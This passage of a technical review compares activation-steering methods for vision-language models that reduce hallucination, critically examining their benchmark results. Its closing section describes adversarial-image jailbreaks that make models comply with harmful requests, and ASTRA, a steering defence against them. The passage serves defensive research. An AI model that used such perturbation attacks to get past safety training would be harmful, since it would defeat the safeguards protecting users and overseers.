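To build the truthfulness vectors, Yin and colleagues took questions from AMBER and from SEED, a multiple-choice benchmark, and sorted them by meaning into four clusters. They gave the model each image and question twice, once followed by the right answer and once by a wrong one. The wrong answer was the opposite one for yes/no questions and a random incorrect option for multiple-choice questions. For each cluster i, they averaged the differences between the two runs in the heads' last-token activations to get a vector D_i,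 then used principal component analysis to remove some of the noise. The database stores each D_i under a key, which is the average sentence embedding (a vector that represents a text's meaning) of the cluster's questions. DMAS computes a new question's embedding and retrieves the D_i with the most similar key.

The perception vector, D_v, also starts from an object detector, YOLOv11, which lists the objects in a picture. One input combines the clean picture with the sentence "The image depicts" and this list. The other combines a noised picture with the same sentence and an equally long list of absent objects. D_v is the difference between the two sets of activations. In ICT only the picture changes, but here the list changes too, so D_v reflects both the truth of the description and the quality of the image. It probably overlaps with the truthfulness vectors.

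DMAS adds both vectors to the heads' outputs:

head′ = head + α · M_f · D_f + β · M_v · D_v

Here D_f is the retrieved truthfulness vector. M_f is 1 for the K heads with the largest values in D_f and 0 for all others, and M_v is defined the same way for D_v.

Yin and colleagues found the largest truthfulness differences in layer 30 and the largest perception differences in layer 31, and conclude that different heads serve the two functions. But activations tend to grow in later layers, so choosing heads by the size of the difference favours those layers whatever the heads do. ICT, which chose heads by how well they detect noise, selected heads in much earlier layers. The two methods probably disagree because they choose heads differently, and neither paper tests which way of choosing is better.

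### How much the changing vector contributes

Yin and colleagues tested DMAS mainly on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, has four parts related to hallucination (existence, count, position and colour), each worth up to 200 points. In each cell, the first number is without steering and the second is with DMAS.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| MME, four parts | 565 → 660 | 587 → 633 |
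| POPE accuracy, MSCOCO | 81.4 → 86.8 | 83.7 → 87.6 |
| POPE accuracy, GQA | 78.3 → 85.3 | 77.5 → 84.4 |
| CHAIR_S | 51.0 → 30.8 | – |
| CHAIR_I | 15.2 → 11.4 | – |

The headline gain of 95 points on MME is too high. DMAS used greedy decoding, and a later table in the same paper gives the unsteered LLaVA-1.5 a score of 605 with greedy decoding. With greedy decoding for both, the gain is 55 points, 45 of them for position and colour. Each part of MME has only 60 questions, and a single corrected answer can add five points, so 55 points could mean as few as eleven more correct answers.

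On the MSCOCO portion of POPE, LLaVA-1.5's recall rose from 72.8% to 86.6%. The share of absent objects it wrongly identified as present, calculated from accuracy and recall, also rose, from about 10% to 13%. As with VTI, the model mainly recognised more of the objects that were there. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, ICT's fixed vectors did just as well for this model, with 87.4% on MSCOCO and 85.3% on GQA.

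The CHAIR result is even weaker evidence for changing the vector with the input. DMAS searches its database using only the text of the question. A CHAIR test normally gives the same instruction for every picture, so DMAS would retrieve the same vector every time. In that case, a fixed vector produced the drop in CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 30.8%. The truthfulness vector accounts for most of the drop, since CHAIR_S is 34.2% with that vector alone and 42.4% with the perception vector alone. Yin and colleagues do not report recall or caption length.

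MME tests the benefit of a vector that changes with the input more directly, because its questions vary. When Yin and colleagues merged all the truthfulness vectors into one, scores fell on every part for both models, and Qwen-VL did worse on position than it did without steering. Four clusters worked best, although they chose that number on MME itself.

Another experiment is more informative because it changes the data used to build the database. When Yin and colleagues rebuilt the database from POPE, whose questions are all about existence, LLaVA-1.5 scored 153 for colour, compared with 173 with the original database and 148 without steering. For position, it scored 123 with the POPE database, 133 with the original and 113 without steering. A database built from PhD, a dataset with varied questions, did as well as the original. Vectors from questions about existence thus did little for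 colour, as one would expect if the direction depends on the subject of the question.

The steered models also did well outside the hallucination tests. LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet rose from 38.9 to 39.3, while ICT lowered it to 33.4. With steering, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy also rose from 52.8% to 62.3% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 43.4% to 56.0% on ViQuAE, which tests knowledge about named people and things. A steering vector can't supply missing knowledge, so on ViQuAE it must have helped the model use knowledge it already had or answer in the expected form. The gains varied by model. On MMVP, a test of fine visual distinctions, LLaVA-1.5 gained 24 points and Qwen-VL only 2, and improvements on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 were also smaller.

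### Learning to Steer: predicting a vector for each input

Four vectors are still a coarse division. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) wanted a separate vector for every input. In their safety example, the model should decline to help with a crime, but it should answer a financial question and suggest a professional. A refusal vector is wrong for the financial question.

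Their starting point is a method they call prompt-to-steer, or P2S. For an input X, they write two continuations, one with the wanted behaviour and one with its opposite. For a harmful request, one continuation treats the activity as dangerous and the other as harmless. For a request for advice, one refers the user to a human expert and the other to AI. They run the model on both and subtract the activations at one layer:

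z_X = h(X followed by the wanted continuation) − h(X followed by the unwanted one)

Adding αz_X while the model answers X steers it towards the wanted behaviour. But whoever writes the continuations must already know which behaviour is right for X. For hallucination, the wanted continuation is the correct answer, so steering the reply to "Is there a couch in the image?" requires knowing whether there is a couch. P2S can therefore serve only as a benchmark for what a perfect choice of vector might achieve.

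Learn-to-steer, or L2S, replaces that knowledge with a prediction. Parekh and colleagues compute z_X for many training inputs whose right behaviour they know. They also record c_X, the activation at the last token of the ordinary question, before any answer. A small network g then learns to predict one from the other by minimising the average of

‖z_X − g(c_X)‖²

In practice, L2S adds two terms to this error, which helps slightly. The network g has two layers with 100 units between them, about 0.8 million parameters in total. Training does not change the vision-language model. For a new input, the model reads the image and question as usual, g turns the resulting activation into a vector, and L2S adds this vector at one middle layer for every generated token. *SteerVLM* (2025) similarly trains a module, which predicts its adjustments from a pair of prompts that describe the target behaviour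 and its opposite.

#### Hallucination

Parekh and colleagues used 70% of the 9,000 MSCOCO questions in POPE for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 in per cent:

| Steering | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.1 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| random vector | 83.7 | 80.1 | 71.2 |
| fixed average of all z_X | 83.5 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| L2S | 87.7 | 83.8 | 79.2 |
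| P2S (knows the answer) | 89.9 | 88.3 | 83.4 |

The fixed vector does slightly worse than no steering because the differences it averages largely cancel. For the half of the questions whose answer is "yes", z_X points from "no" to "yes", and for the other half it points from "yes" to "no". This explanation is simpler than the one Parekh and colleagues give, which is the variety of objects in the questions. Almost any fixed vector built this way would fail, so the result is a good argument against averaging these particular differences. It is not an argument against fixed vectors in general, because VTI and ICT build theirs from different contrasts.

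It also makes clear what the network has to learn. To predict z_X, g must work out from the model's activation whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". In effect it is a classifier trained on 6,300 labelled questions, and its success suggests that the activation contains evidence about the picture that the unsteered model fails to use. There is a less favourable possibility. All the questions concern the same 500 images, and Parekh and colleagues do not mention keeping the images for training and testing apart. If they didn't, the network may partly have learned what is in those particular pictures. (The paper also gives F1 scores, but they follow exactly from the accuracies and add no information.)

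Captions are a harder test because the network never trained on them. On 500 MSCOCO images, L2S lowered CHAIR_S from 52.8% to 51.8% and CHAIR_I from 17.3% to 16.1%, assuming the table's two column labels are swapped, as they appear to be. The drop in CHAIR_S is very small, equal to five fewer captions with an invented object. Recall rose from 71.2% to 73.5% and length hardly changed, so the captions were no less complete. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Parekh and colleagues used as a judge, preferred the steered caption in 64% of cases, but this may reflect better descriptions more than fewer hallucinations.

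#### Safety

For safety, Parekh and colleagues used 1,531 image-and-text requests from MMSafetyBench. In each request, writing at the bottom of the image names an activity and the typed text asks for the steps. Nine of the twelve categories cover harmful or illegal activities, and the other three cover legal, financial and health advice. The unsafe score in the table is the share of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard rates as unsafe, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards. The next column applies only to the three advice categories.

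| Steering | Unsafe score | Refers user to an expert | Quality (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.276 | 25.0% | 6.92 |
| random vector | 0.183 | 22.4% | 6.36 |
| fixed, all continuations averaged | 0.161 | 32.9% | 6.61 |
| fixed, harmful-activity continuations only | 0.089 | 27.6% | 6.42 |
| L2S | 0.082 | 39.5% | 6.56 |
| P2S | 0.094 | 38.2% | 6.49 |

A random vector removes a third of the unsafe answers, which shows how much of a safety gain can come from simply disturbing the model. L2S and a fixed vector built only from the continuations for harmful activities both do far better, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75). If the only aim is to stop harmful answers, this experiment gives no reason to prefer L2S over the fixed vector.

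L2S has the advantage of also handling requests for advice. Parekh and colleagues noticed that the fixed harmful-activity vector often made the model treat innocent questions, such as one about staying financially stable, as dangerous, while L2S kept a neutral tone. The percentages in the table fit a test set of 76 such questions, so L2S would have recommended an expert in 30 answers, and the two fixed vectors in 25 and 21. These differences are small, and they detected the recommendations by searching for phrases such as "consult with".

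It's also unclear whether this task needs a different vector for every input. Vectors from the same pair of continuations were very similar, and those from different pairs were dissimilar, so the data contain only about three distinct directions: one each for harmful activities, legal and financial advice, and health advice. A simple classifier that picks one of three stored vectors, much as DMAS does, might work as well as a network that predicts 4,096 numbers. Parekh and colleagues did not include this comparison.

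### OSGA: one vector from one example

Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that one vector works across inputs as long as the task stays the same. Their method, OSGA, finds the vector from a single example and adds it to the visual tokens of every image at one layer. They use separate vectors for hallucination and safety.

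OSGA does not subtract activations. It treats the vector v as a set of 4,096 adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The example is one image with a better caption y⁺ and a worse caption y⁻, both written by the model. The vector should make the words of the first more probable and those of the second less probable, so OSGA minimises

L(v) = −Σ log P(y⁺_k; v) − Σ log(1 − P(y⁻_k; v)) + penalty

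where P is the model's probability for the k-th token of a caption, given the image and the preceding tokens. The penalty keeps v close to a reference vector, because one example leaves many possible solutions. To get the reference, a text-to-image model draws a picture from the model's own caption, and OSGA subtracts the features of that picture from those of the real one, each with its own weight. If the caption contains an invented fork, the drawing will probably show a fork, and the difference points away from it.

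The example must be one that the model answers inconsistently. To find it, Shi and colleagues generate several answers for each candidate, score them and choose the candidate whose scores vary most. For hallucination, they score the answers with CHAIR, which needs labels for the objects in the image. They call the procedure self-supervised because the model writes both captions, but choosing the example still requires a pool of labelled images.

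On LLaVA-1.5, OSGA lowered CHAIR_S from 53.0% to 28.8%, slightly better than DMAS, and CHAIR_I from 14.0% to 7.7%. Recall fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, so the captions still mentioned most of the real objects. With randomly chosen examples, CHAIR_S was about as low, but average recall dropped to 67.4%. A poorly chosen example therefore produces a vector that makes the model leave out more real objects.

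A comparison in the same paper favours input-dependent vectors. Shi and colleagues tested the reference vector without the optimisation step. CHAIR_S was 47.8% when they computed the vector afresh for every image. It was 51.4%, with a spread of 3.1 points, when they computed the vector from one random image and used it for all the others, which is hardly different from the unsteered 53.0%. OSGA's improvement thus comes from optimising the vector, not from keeping it fixed. Nobody has yet tried the same optimisation separately for each image, which would be slow and would need a better and a worse caption each time.

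The improvement was smaller on Qwen2-VL, where the average of the two CHAIR measures fell only from 14.9% to 13.3%. Shi and colleagues also warn that the gains are limited for yes/no questions, where the vector can easily overfit and make the model give the same answer every time. In their safety test, the model had to recognise abusive memes. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 56%, but this does not show whether one vector would make a model refuse harmful requests.

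### Direct comparisons

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. OSGA's best result is for captions, where every input has the same instruction, and DMAS probably uses a single vector there too. The evidence for varying the vector comes from mixed sets of questions, such as MME, or from requests that call for different behaviour.

Chen, Cai and colleagues tested this on CV-Bench, which mixes questions about spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. Their method, MAST, stores several example vectors per task, compares the activation for a new question with those of the stored examples, and combines the vectors of the three closest. Unlike DMAS, it therefore takes the image into account. MAST raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 50.9% to 68.0%. Fixed vectors, even with the best strength for each, and a random vector left accuracy close to the unsteered score.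 With only one cluster per task, MAST's accuracy fell to 39.5%.

These large differences may not be mainly about vision. The unsteered model scored 23% on the distance questions, which have two options, so guessing would give about 50%. A score so far below chance probably means the model often failed to answer in the expected form. MAST reached 99.6% on depth. Steering may have corrected the form of the answers or a preference for one option, and either correction could also require different vectors for different tasks.

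On POPE, where the questions are more alike, MAST improved accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.1 points, while a standard fixed vector lowered it by 0.8 to 1.4. L2S gained 0.1 points in the random setting and lost 1.0 and 1.5 in the other two, whereas Parekh and colleagues reported gains of 2 to 4 points. Chen, Cai and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing better, but they also took their examples from different images than the test questions. If they trained L2S on those examples, its weaker result would be consistent with the suspicion that the original network had learned about the test images.

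Other researchers vary more than the vector's direction. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in text-only models, choosing the layers separately for each input beat the best of 4,960 fixed combinations in most configurations. In *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) vary steering the most, computing a new vector for every word and layer from the model's current attention to the image. On LLaVA-1.5, this lowered CHAIR_S from 52.2% to 27.8%, about the same as OSGA's single vector.

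Hu and colleagues' ablation on AMBER suggests that when the model is steered matters at least as much as the direction. With the changing vectors alone, only 6.5% of descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 33.2% for the unsteered model, but the share of real objects mentioned fell from 50.9% to 17.4%. A further adjustment to the vectors raised this share to 28.2%. It reached 50.3% only after they added a rule for steering some words and not others, with hallucinations in 22.9% of descriptions.

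### What the methods cost

The methods differ mainly in what they need before they can run.

| Method | Labelled data | Other models for preparation | Extra work for each new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 1,500 questions with answers | object detector | adding fixed vectors, up to 3% more time |
| DMAS | AMBER and SEED questions with answers | object detector, sentence-embedding model | one text embedding and a search among four keys |
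| L2S | 6,300 questions for hallucination, about 1,200 requests for safety | none | one pass through a small network |
| OSGA | a pool of images with object labels, from which it uses one | text-to-image model | adding one fixed vector |
| MAST | 1,200 examples for POPE | none | comparison with stored examples |

Training the L2S network takes about a minute for hallucination and 10 to 20 seconds for safety on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. Most of the preparation time goes into running the vision-language model on both continuations of every training input. MAST's database takes up about one megabyte, compared with 16 kilobytes for a single vector. DMAS gave almost the same results with a quarter of the examples from its two source benchmarks.

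The search for good settings may take more computation than any of this. DMAS requires choosing two strengths and the number of heads, and the ranges that Yin and colleagues give allow 726 combinations. They mention no separate data for this search, and neither do Liu and colleagues for VTI.

Input-dependent methods also add the risk of choosing the wrong vector. DMAS always retrieves the closest of its four vectors, even for a question unlike any in its database, and L2S always predicts one. When Chen, Cai and colleagues added a step to MAST that weights the directions by the predicted task, average accuracy rose by another eight points, but accuracy on depth questions fell from 99.6% to 90.4% because the classifier often mistook them for distance questions. Ignoring uncertain predictions restored the depth score and kept about six points of the eight-point gain.

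## Smaller interventions and results on recent models

VTI adds a vector at every layer and every token, and when Wu and colleagues reran it on Qwen2.5-VL, the model's MM-Vet score fell by almost 14 points. Their method, REVIS, published in February 2026, adds one vector at one layer, and only at tokens that look risky. They also tested REVIS on several models released since 2025, where it is less clear that steering against hallucination still achieves much.

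### How REVIS builds its vector

Wu and colleagues argue that an ordinary steering vector mixes visual evidence with language habit, so steering more strongly also strengthens the habit. They estimate the two separately, using 100 photographs that each have a true and a false caption. The model reads a fixed text each time, and they record the activation at the end of the text.

The first vector compares the true caption with and without its photograph:

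v_raw = mean of (h[image, true caption] − h[no image, true caption])

The text is the same both times, so the difference comes from the image. The second vector is meant to represent guessing. Without any image, it compares the false caption with a refusal such as "I don't see any image here":

v_prior = mean of (h[no image, false caption] − h[no image, refusal])

REVIS then removes from v_raw the part that lies along v_prior:

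v_vis = v_raw − [(v_raw · v_prior) / ‖v_prior‖²] · v_prior

For example, if v_raw = (3, 4) and v_prior = (2, 0), the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5, and v_vis = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4). Since v_vis is perpendicular to v_prior, adding it does not move the activation along the guessing direction.

It's unclear how well v_prior isolates guessing. A true caption would differ from a refusal in many of the same ways a false caption does, so v_prior may mostly represent the difference between describing a scene and declining to describe it.

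The main evidence for the separation is that the model still worked at a steering strength of 1.6 with v_vis. With v_raw, a strength of about 0.7 made it repeat itself endlessly or write nothing, which brought CHAIR down to a meaningless zero. However, v_vis is shorter than v_raw, and the formulas do not rescale it. Wu and colleagues say that v_raw and v_prior have a high cosine similarity in deep layers. If that similarity were 0.9, v_vis would be only 44% as long as v_raw, and steering with it at 1.6 would change the activations by the same amount as steering with v_raw at 0.7. A comparison at equal length would show whether the direction itself is safer.

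### Where and when REVIS acts

To choose the layer, Wu and colleagues ask the model yes/no questions about 100 other images and collect its activations for right and wrong answers. They define the risk of an activation as

R(h) = −cos(h, v_vis)

so the risk is high when the activation points away from the visual vector. Starting from the last layer and going backwards, they take the first layer at which wrong answers have a higher average risk than right ones. (The detailed algorithm in the appendix then takes the layer with the largest gap instead, which need not be the same one.)

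The results depend heavily on which layer is steered. In LLaVA-1.5, steering at layer 30 gave a CHAIR_S of 30% and an MM-Vet score of 33.5. Steering at layer 31 gave 51% and 12.3, and steering at layer 27 made the model repeat itself endlessly. Qwen2.5-VL was less sensitive, but moving from layer 27 to layer 26 still raised CHAIR_S from 25% to 32%.

At each new token, REVIS computes the risk and compares it with a threshold τ:

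h′ = h + α · v_vis if R(h) > τ, and h′ = h otherwise

For Qwen2.5-VL, τ is the 80th percentile of the risks for right answers, so about a fifth of the right answers in the calibration data would also trigger steering. Checking the risk against τ before steering is essential for LLaVA-1.5, which got stuck repeating "until" without this check. The check makes almost no difference for Qwen2.5-VL, where steering every token gave the same CHAIR_S and a slightly higher MM-Vet score.

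The chosen layers are all near the end of the network, where little computation remains before the model outputs a word. The vector may therefore work much like raising the scores of some words and lowering the scores of others by fixed amounts. When Wu and colleagues raised the vector's strength to 1.5 in one LLaVA-1.5 example, the entire description became "image.jpg)".

### What REVIS changes in Qwen2.5-VL

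REVIS avoids the damage VTI caused. With REVIS, Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score rose from 70.2 to 72.2, and its MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 34.8% to 35.7%. Generation took about 0.025 seconds per token with or without steering.

On POPE, average accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.0% and recall from 79.8% to 86.4%. These figures imply that the model also said "yes" to more absent objects, 6.4% of them instead of 3.4%. A general shift towards "yes" would improve an overcautious model's scores in the same way. REVIS had the opposite effect on InternVL3.5, which says "yes" too readily. The share of absent objects it wrongly affirmed fell from about 16% to 12%, and recall fell by three points.

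CHAIR_S fell from 31% to 25%, but CHAIR_I stayed at about 8%. As with VTI on LLaVA-1.5, the captions may just name fewer objects. Wu and colleagues don't report recall or caption length, so readers can't check whether they do.

The test also used only 100 images, so each percentage point of CHAIR_S is one caption. At six strengths from 1.0 to 2.0, CHAIR_S was 27, 26, 29, 25, 30 and 29%, with no clear trend. The headline result uses the strength that gave the lowest value, 25%. The average over all six is 27.7%, which would make the improvement about three points instead of six.

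### Steering fewer words or fewer features

Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the image strongly affects the probability of only a few words, so their method, Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering (TLVS, June 2026), varies the steering strength from word to word. They take the 5% of tokens that depend most on the image and the 5% that depend least, derive a vector from the difference between their activations, and refine it by gradient descent on answers that people had corrected. As the model writes, TLVS predicts each word with and without the image, and steers more strongly the more the two predictions differ. It steers every layer except the first and last. On Qwen2.5-VL, the refined vector at a fixed strength lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 29.0% to 20.0%, and varying the strength lowered it further to 16.7%. Varying the strength also kept most of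 the coverage of real objects, which was 51.6% without steering, 48.9% at the fixed strength and 51.2% with the varying one. The second prediction raises the running time from 31 to 64 milliseconds per token.

Another approach finds narrower directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, so that each direction tends to represent one recognisable feature. In *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, Hua, He and colleagues (2025) used one built for LLaVA-NeXT to find the feature most typical of invented objects and the one most typical of real objects. At a single layer, they add the "real" direction to the visual tokens and subtract the "invented" one from the words already written. CHAIR_S fell from 29.6% to 25.2% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 49.4% to 41.1% in LLaVA-1.5, while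 captions became less than 2% shorter. Reversing the directions increased hallucination, which suggests that the gain does not come from disturbing the activations alone. But GPT-4o graded LLaVA-NeXT's answers on another benchmark as less detailed (5.3 instead of 6.0) and LLaVA-1.5's as less accurate (4.7 instead of 5.3). The method uses only two directions but makes a large change, adding a vector 60% to 80% as long as the activation itself in these two models. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) instead selects features by comparing clean and noisy images, and strengthens those that are specific to the image.

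### How caption length affects CHAIR

Wu and colleagues ran the CHAIR test with three limits on caption length. The table gives CHAIR_S in per cent, first without steering and then with REVIS.

| Model | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 14 → 7 | 28 → 20 | 31 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 9 → 8 | 22 → 18 | 52 → 46 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 8 → 8 | 17 → 14 | 45 → 43 |

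Without steering, Qwen3-VL's score on the same images rises from 8% to 45% as the caption length limit increases. With greedy decoding, the long captions begin with the same words as the short ones. By comparison, REVIS changes the score by zero to three points.

Longer captions have more chances to include an invented object, which explains part of the increase. If each object had a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, 14% of captions with three objects would contain an invented one, and 40% of captions with ten. But objects mentioned later are also more likely to be invented. CHAIR_I, which does not rise with caption length alone, went from 3.4% to 9.1%. Since the long captions include the objects from the short ones, more than 9% of the objects added later must be invented.

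The token limit can reverse the ranking of models. At 64 tokens, Qwen3-VL and the larger Qwen2.5-VL look better than the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, but at 512 they look much worse. The smaller model's score hardly changes after 128 tokens, probably because most of its captions have ended by then. A high CHAIR_S at 512 tokens may therefore reflect long captions rather than poor visual perception.

CHAIR can also make more mistakes on longer captions. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy an afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as an invented object. It can also mistake the colour orange for the fruit. If recent models add more remarks about atmosphere and purpose, some of their apparent hallucinations will be scoring errors like the one in the park example.

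### Do the gains shrink on newer models?

The next table compares each method's results on models released since 2025 with its results on LLaVA-1.5, from 2023. DMAS retrieves a vector according to the question, and DARES, by Hu and colleagues, computes a new vector for every word and layer. The REVIS figures for the Qwen models are for the 512-token limit, which DMAS and DARES also used.

| Method | Model | CHAIR_S | Relative change | CHAIR_I |
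|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVIS | LLaVA-1.5 | 54 → 30 | −44% | 15.8 → 14.2 |
| REVIS | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 31 → 25 | −19% | 8.1 → 8.2 |
| REVIS | Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 52 → 46 | −12% | 11.1 → 9.0 |
| REVIS | InternVL3 | 29 → 24 | −17% | 8.4 → 7.9 |
| REVIS | InternVL3.5 | 30 → 23 | −23% | 9.1 → 5.7 |
| REVIS | Qwen3-VL | 45 → 43 | −4% | 9.1 → 7.9 |
| DMAS | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0 → 30.8 | −40% | 15.2 → 11.4 |
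| DMAS | Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4 → 43.2 | −9% | 10.0 → 9.5 |
| DMAS | InternVL3 | 28.4 → 26.4 | −7% | 7.6 → 6.9 |
| TLVS | LLaVA-1.5 | 46.0 → 31.2 | −32% | 12.8 → 9.7 |
| TLVS | Qwen2.5-VL | 24.0 → 12.0 | −50% | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| DARES | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.2 → 27.8 | −47% | 14.5 → 8.6 |
| DARES | Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 → 26.6 | −27% | 9.6 → 6.7 |

For three of the four methods, the gains are clearly smaller on the newer models, but they do not shrink steadily with each generation. REVIS gained four points on LLaVA-NeXT, from 2024, and seven on the more recent InternVL3.5. DARES gained 24 points on LLaVA-1.5 and one on LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-1.5, on which researchers developed most of these methods, may be unusually easy to improve.

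Its advantage may also be somewhat exaggerated. Yin and colleagues may have taken their unsteered LLaVA-1.5 scores from the VTI paper. If so, the large gain is the difference between their steered scores with greedy decoding and the VTI paper's unsteered scores with beam search. For Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, they used greedy decoding both with and without steering.

TLVS is the exception, as it reduced hallucination proportionally more on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5. Recall fell from 86.7% to 83.9%, so the captions lost few real objects. But TLVS fits the pattern on POPE, where it raised average accuracy by 4.7 points for LLaVA-1.5 and by only 0.4 for Qwen2.5-VL.

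DARES also reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5-VL's captions, but the model mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 27.0% to 20.5%, while coverage of real objects fell from 64.8% to 56.4%. On LLaVA-1.5, DARES lowered coverage by less than a percentage point. In the same comparison, RUDDER, which derives a steering vector from each image and keeps it fixed while the model writes, made Qwen2.5-VL hallucinate slightly more, with a CHAIR_S of 37.0%.

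The methods are hard to compare because their baselines differ. The four papers in the table report 24.0%, 31%, 36.2% and 47.4% for unsteered Qwen2.5-VL, a 23-point range that is wider than any gain on a recent model. Different photographs, prompts, caption lengths and model sizes could all contribute. AMBER coverage also differed, at 51.6% in one paper and 64.8% in another, even though AMBER uses a fixed set of images.

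Wu and colleagues set the steering strength separately for different models, so a small gain on Qwen3-VL could mean that REVIS works poorly on this model or that nobody has found the right settings for it. With 100 images, a gain of two captions could also be chance.

Qwen3-VL probably still has errors left to correct. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) reduced the 8-billion-parameter version's CHAIR_S from 40.0% to 32.0% without steering, by making the model check the image again when it detects a conflict.

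A single steering direction may not be enough to correct some of these errors. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied five models, including Qwen3-VL and two sizes of InternVL3. They identified the attention and feed-forward blocks most associated with false "yes" answers on POPE's adversarial questions, then scaled down their output. This cut false "yes" answers by 40% to 76% on held-out questions. Removing one mean-difference direction from the same blocks brought no reduction in the three models where they tried it. Adding directions from trained classifiers helped, but less than scaling did. The leading direction accounted for only 45% to 69% of the variation in each block's hallucination signal, so a vector along it would miss much of the rest.

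Scaling also lowered accuracy by up to two points while reducing false "yes" errors. A model that makes fewer of these errors without becoming more accurate must be wrongly answering "no" more often.

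## ASTRA: a defence vector taken from adversarial images

Most of the methods described so far try to reduce invented objects. ASTRA is meant to defend against image jailbreaks. It takes its steering vector from the attacking images themselves, whereas the safety experiment by Parekh and colleagues took its vectors from written continuations that treated a request as dangerous or harmless. Wang, Wang and Zhang published the method in *Steering Away from Harm* in November 2024 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025.

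The attacks use adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures whose pixels an attacker has changed to make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. If the changes are small, a photograph of a lizard still looks like a lizard to a person. The harmful request arrives as normal text, so the same image can be used with many requests. The experiments capped the change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, at 16, 32 or 64, or left it unlimited. Even at the smallest limit, Qwen2-VL complied with 67.27% of 110 harmful requests, compared with none when the photograph was unaltered.

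### Building the vector

The perturbation covers the whole picture, but some visual tokens contribute more to the jailbreak than others. ASTRA looks for these tokens first and then measures what they do to the model's activations:

1. Pair an adversarial image with a harmful request and mask a random subset of the visual tokens.
2. Record the log-probability f that the model starts its answer with an agreement such as "Sure".
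3. Repeat this for 96 random subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts f from which tokens were visible.
5. Mask the 15 tokens with the largest weights. Run the model on the intact image and on the masked one, both times with an empty user message, and subtract the two last-token activations at one layer.
6. Average the differences over 16 adversarial images.

The linear model in step 4 is

f ≈ b + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_m g_m

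where g_i is 1 if token i is visible and 0 if it is masked. The weight w_i estimates how much token i raises the log-probability of compliance. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, and 96 measurements can't determine 576 weights, because infinitely many combinations would fit perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore use Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the fitted model attributes the jailbreak to a small number of tokens. This is reasonable if a few tokens really do most of the work. Since the weights simply add up, the model can miss tokens that matter only in combination.

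The steering vector is then

v = (1/16) · Σ [h(image) − h(image with 15 tokens masked)]

Because the user message in step 5 is empty, v doesn't include the topic of any particular request, and neither activation comes from a model answering a harmful request. Wang and colleagues interpret v as the direction of harmful responses, but it could represent something narrower, such as a typical effect of this kind of perturbation. Its effectiveness against other attacks helps to distinguish these possibilities.

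ASTRA repeats the search for influential tokens three times per image, with different harmful requests, for a total of 16 × 3 × 96 = 4,608 runs. The model doesn't have to write an answer in any of them, so the preparation takes fairly little compute. On LLaVA-1.5, the defence stopped improving after a modest number of images.

### Steering only when the activation points along the vector

A fixed push away from v would affect harmless conversations as much as harmful ones. ASTRA makes the push depend on the current activation h:

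h′ = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖, 0) · v/‖v‖

The parts of the formula have these roles:

- h₀ is a typical activation. Wang and colleagues compute it by asking the model "What is the image about?" for 21 ordinary photographs and averaging the activations of the words it writes. Subtracting h₀ is the centering step.
- cos(h − h₀, v) measures how closely the centered activation points along v, from −1 to 1.
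- max(…, 0) switches steering off when the cosine is negative.
- ‖h‖, the length of the activation, keeps the push in proportion to the numbers that the model is working with.
- v/‖v‖ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and the minus sign moves the activation away from it.
- α is the steering strength.

Centering matters because activations tend to cluster far from the origin, so they all make similar angles with v. Suppose h₀ = (8, 6) and v = (1, 0), and a harmless input produces (7, 7) while a harmful one produces (9, 7). Without centering, their cosines with v are nearly the same, at 0.71 and 0.79. Subtracting h₀ gives (−1, 1) and (1, 1), whose cosines are −0.71 and 0.71, so ASTRA steers only the harmful activation.

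Unlike plain addition, ASTRA accounts for how much of the behaviour is already present, but only partly, because the cosine depends on the direction of h − h₀ and not on its length. An activation of (8.1, 6.1) barely differs from the typical one, but its centered cosine is also 0.71, so it gets nearly the same push as (9, 7).

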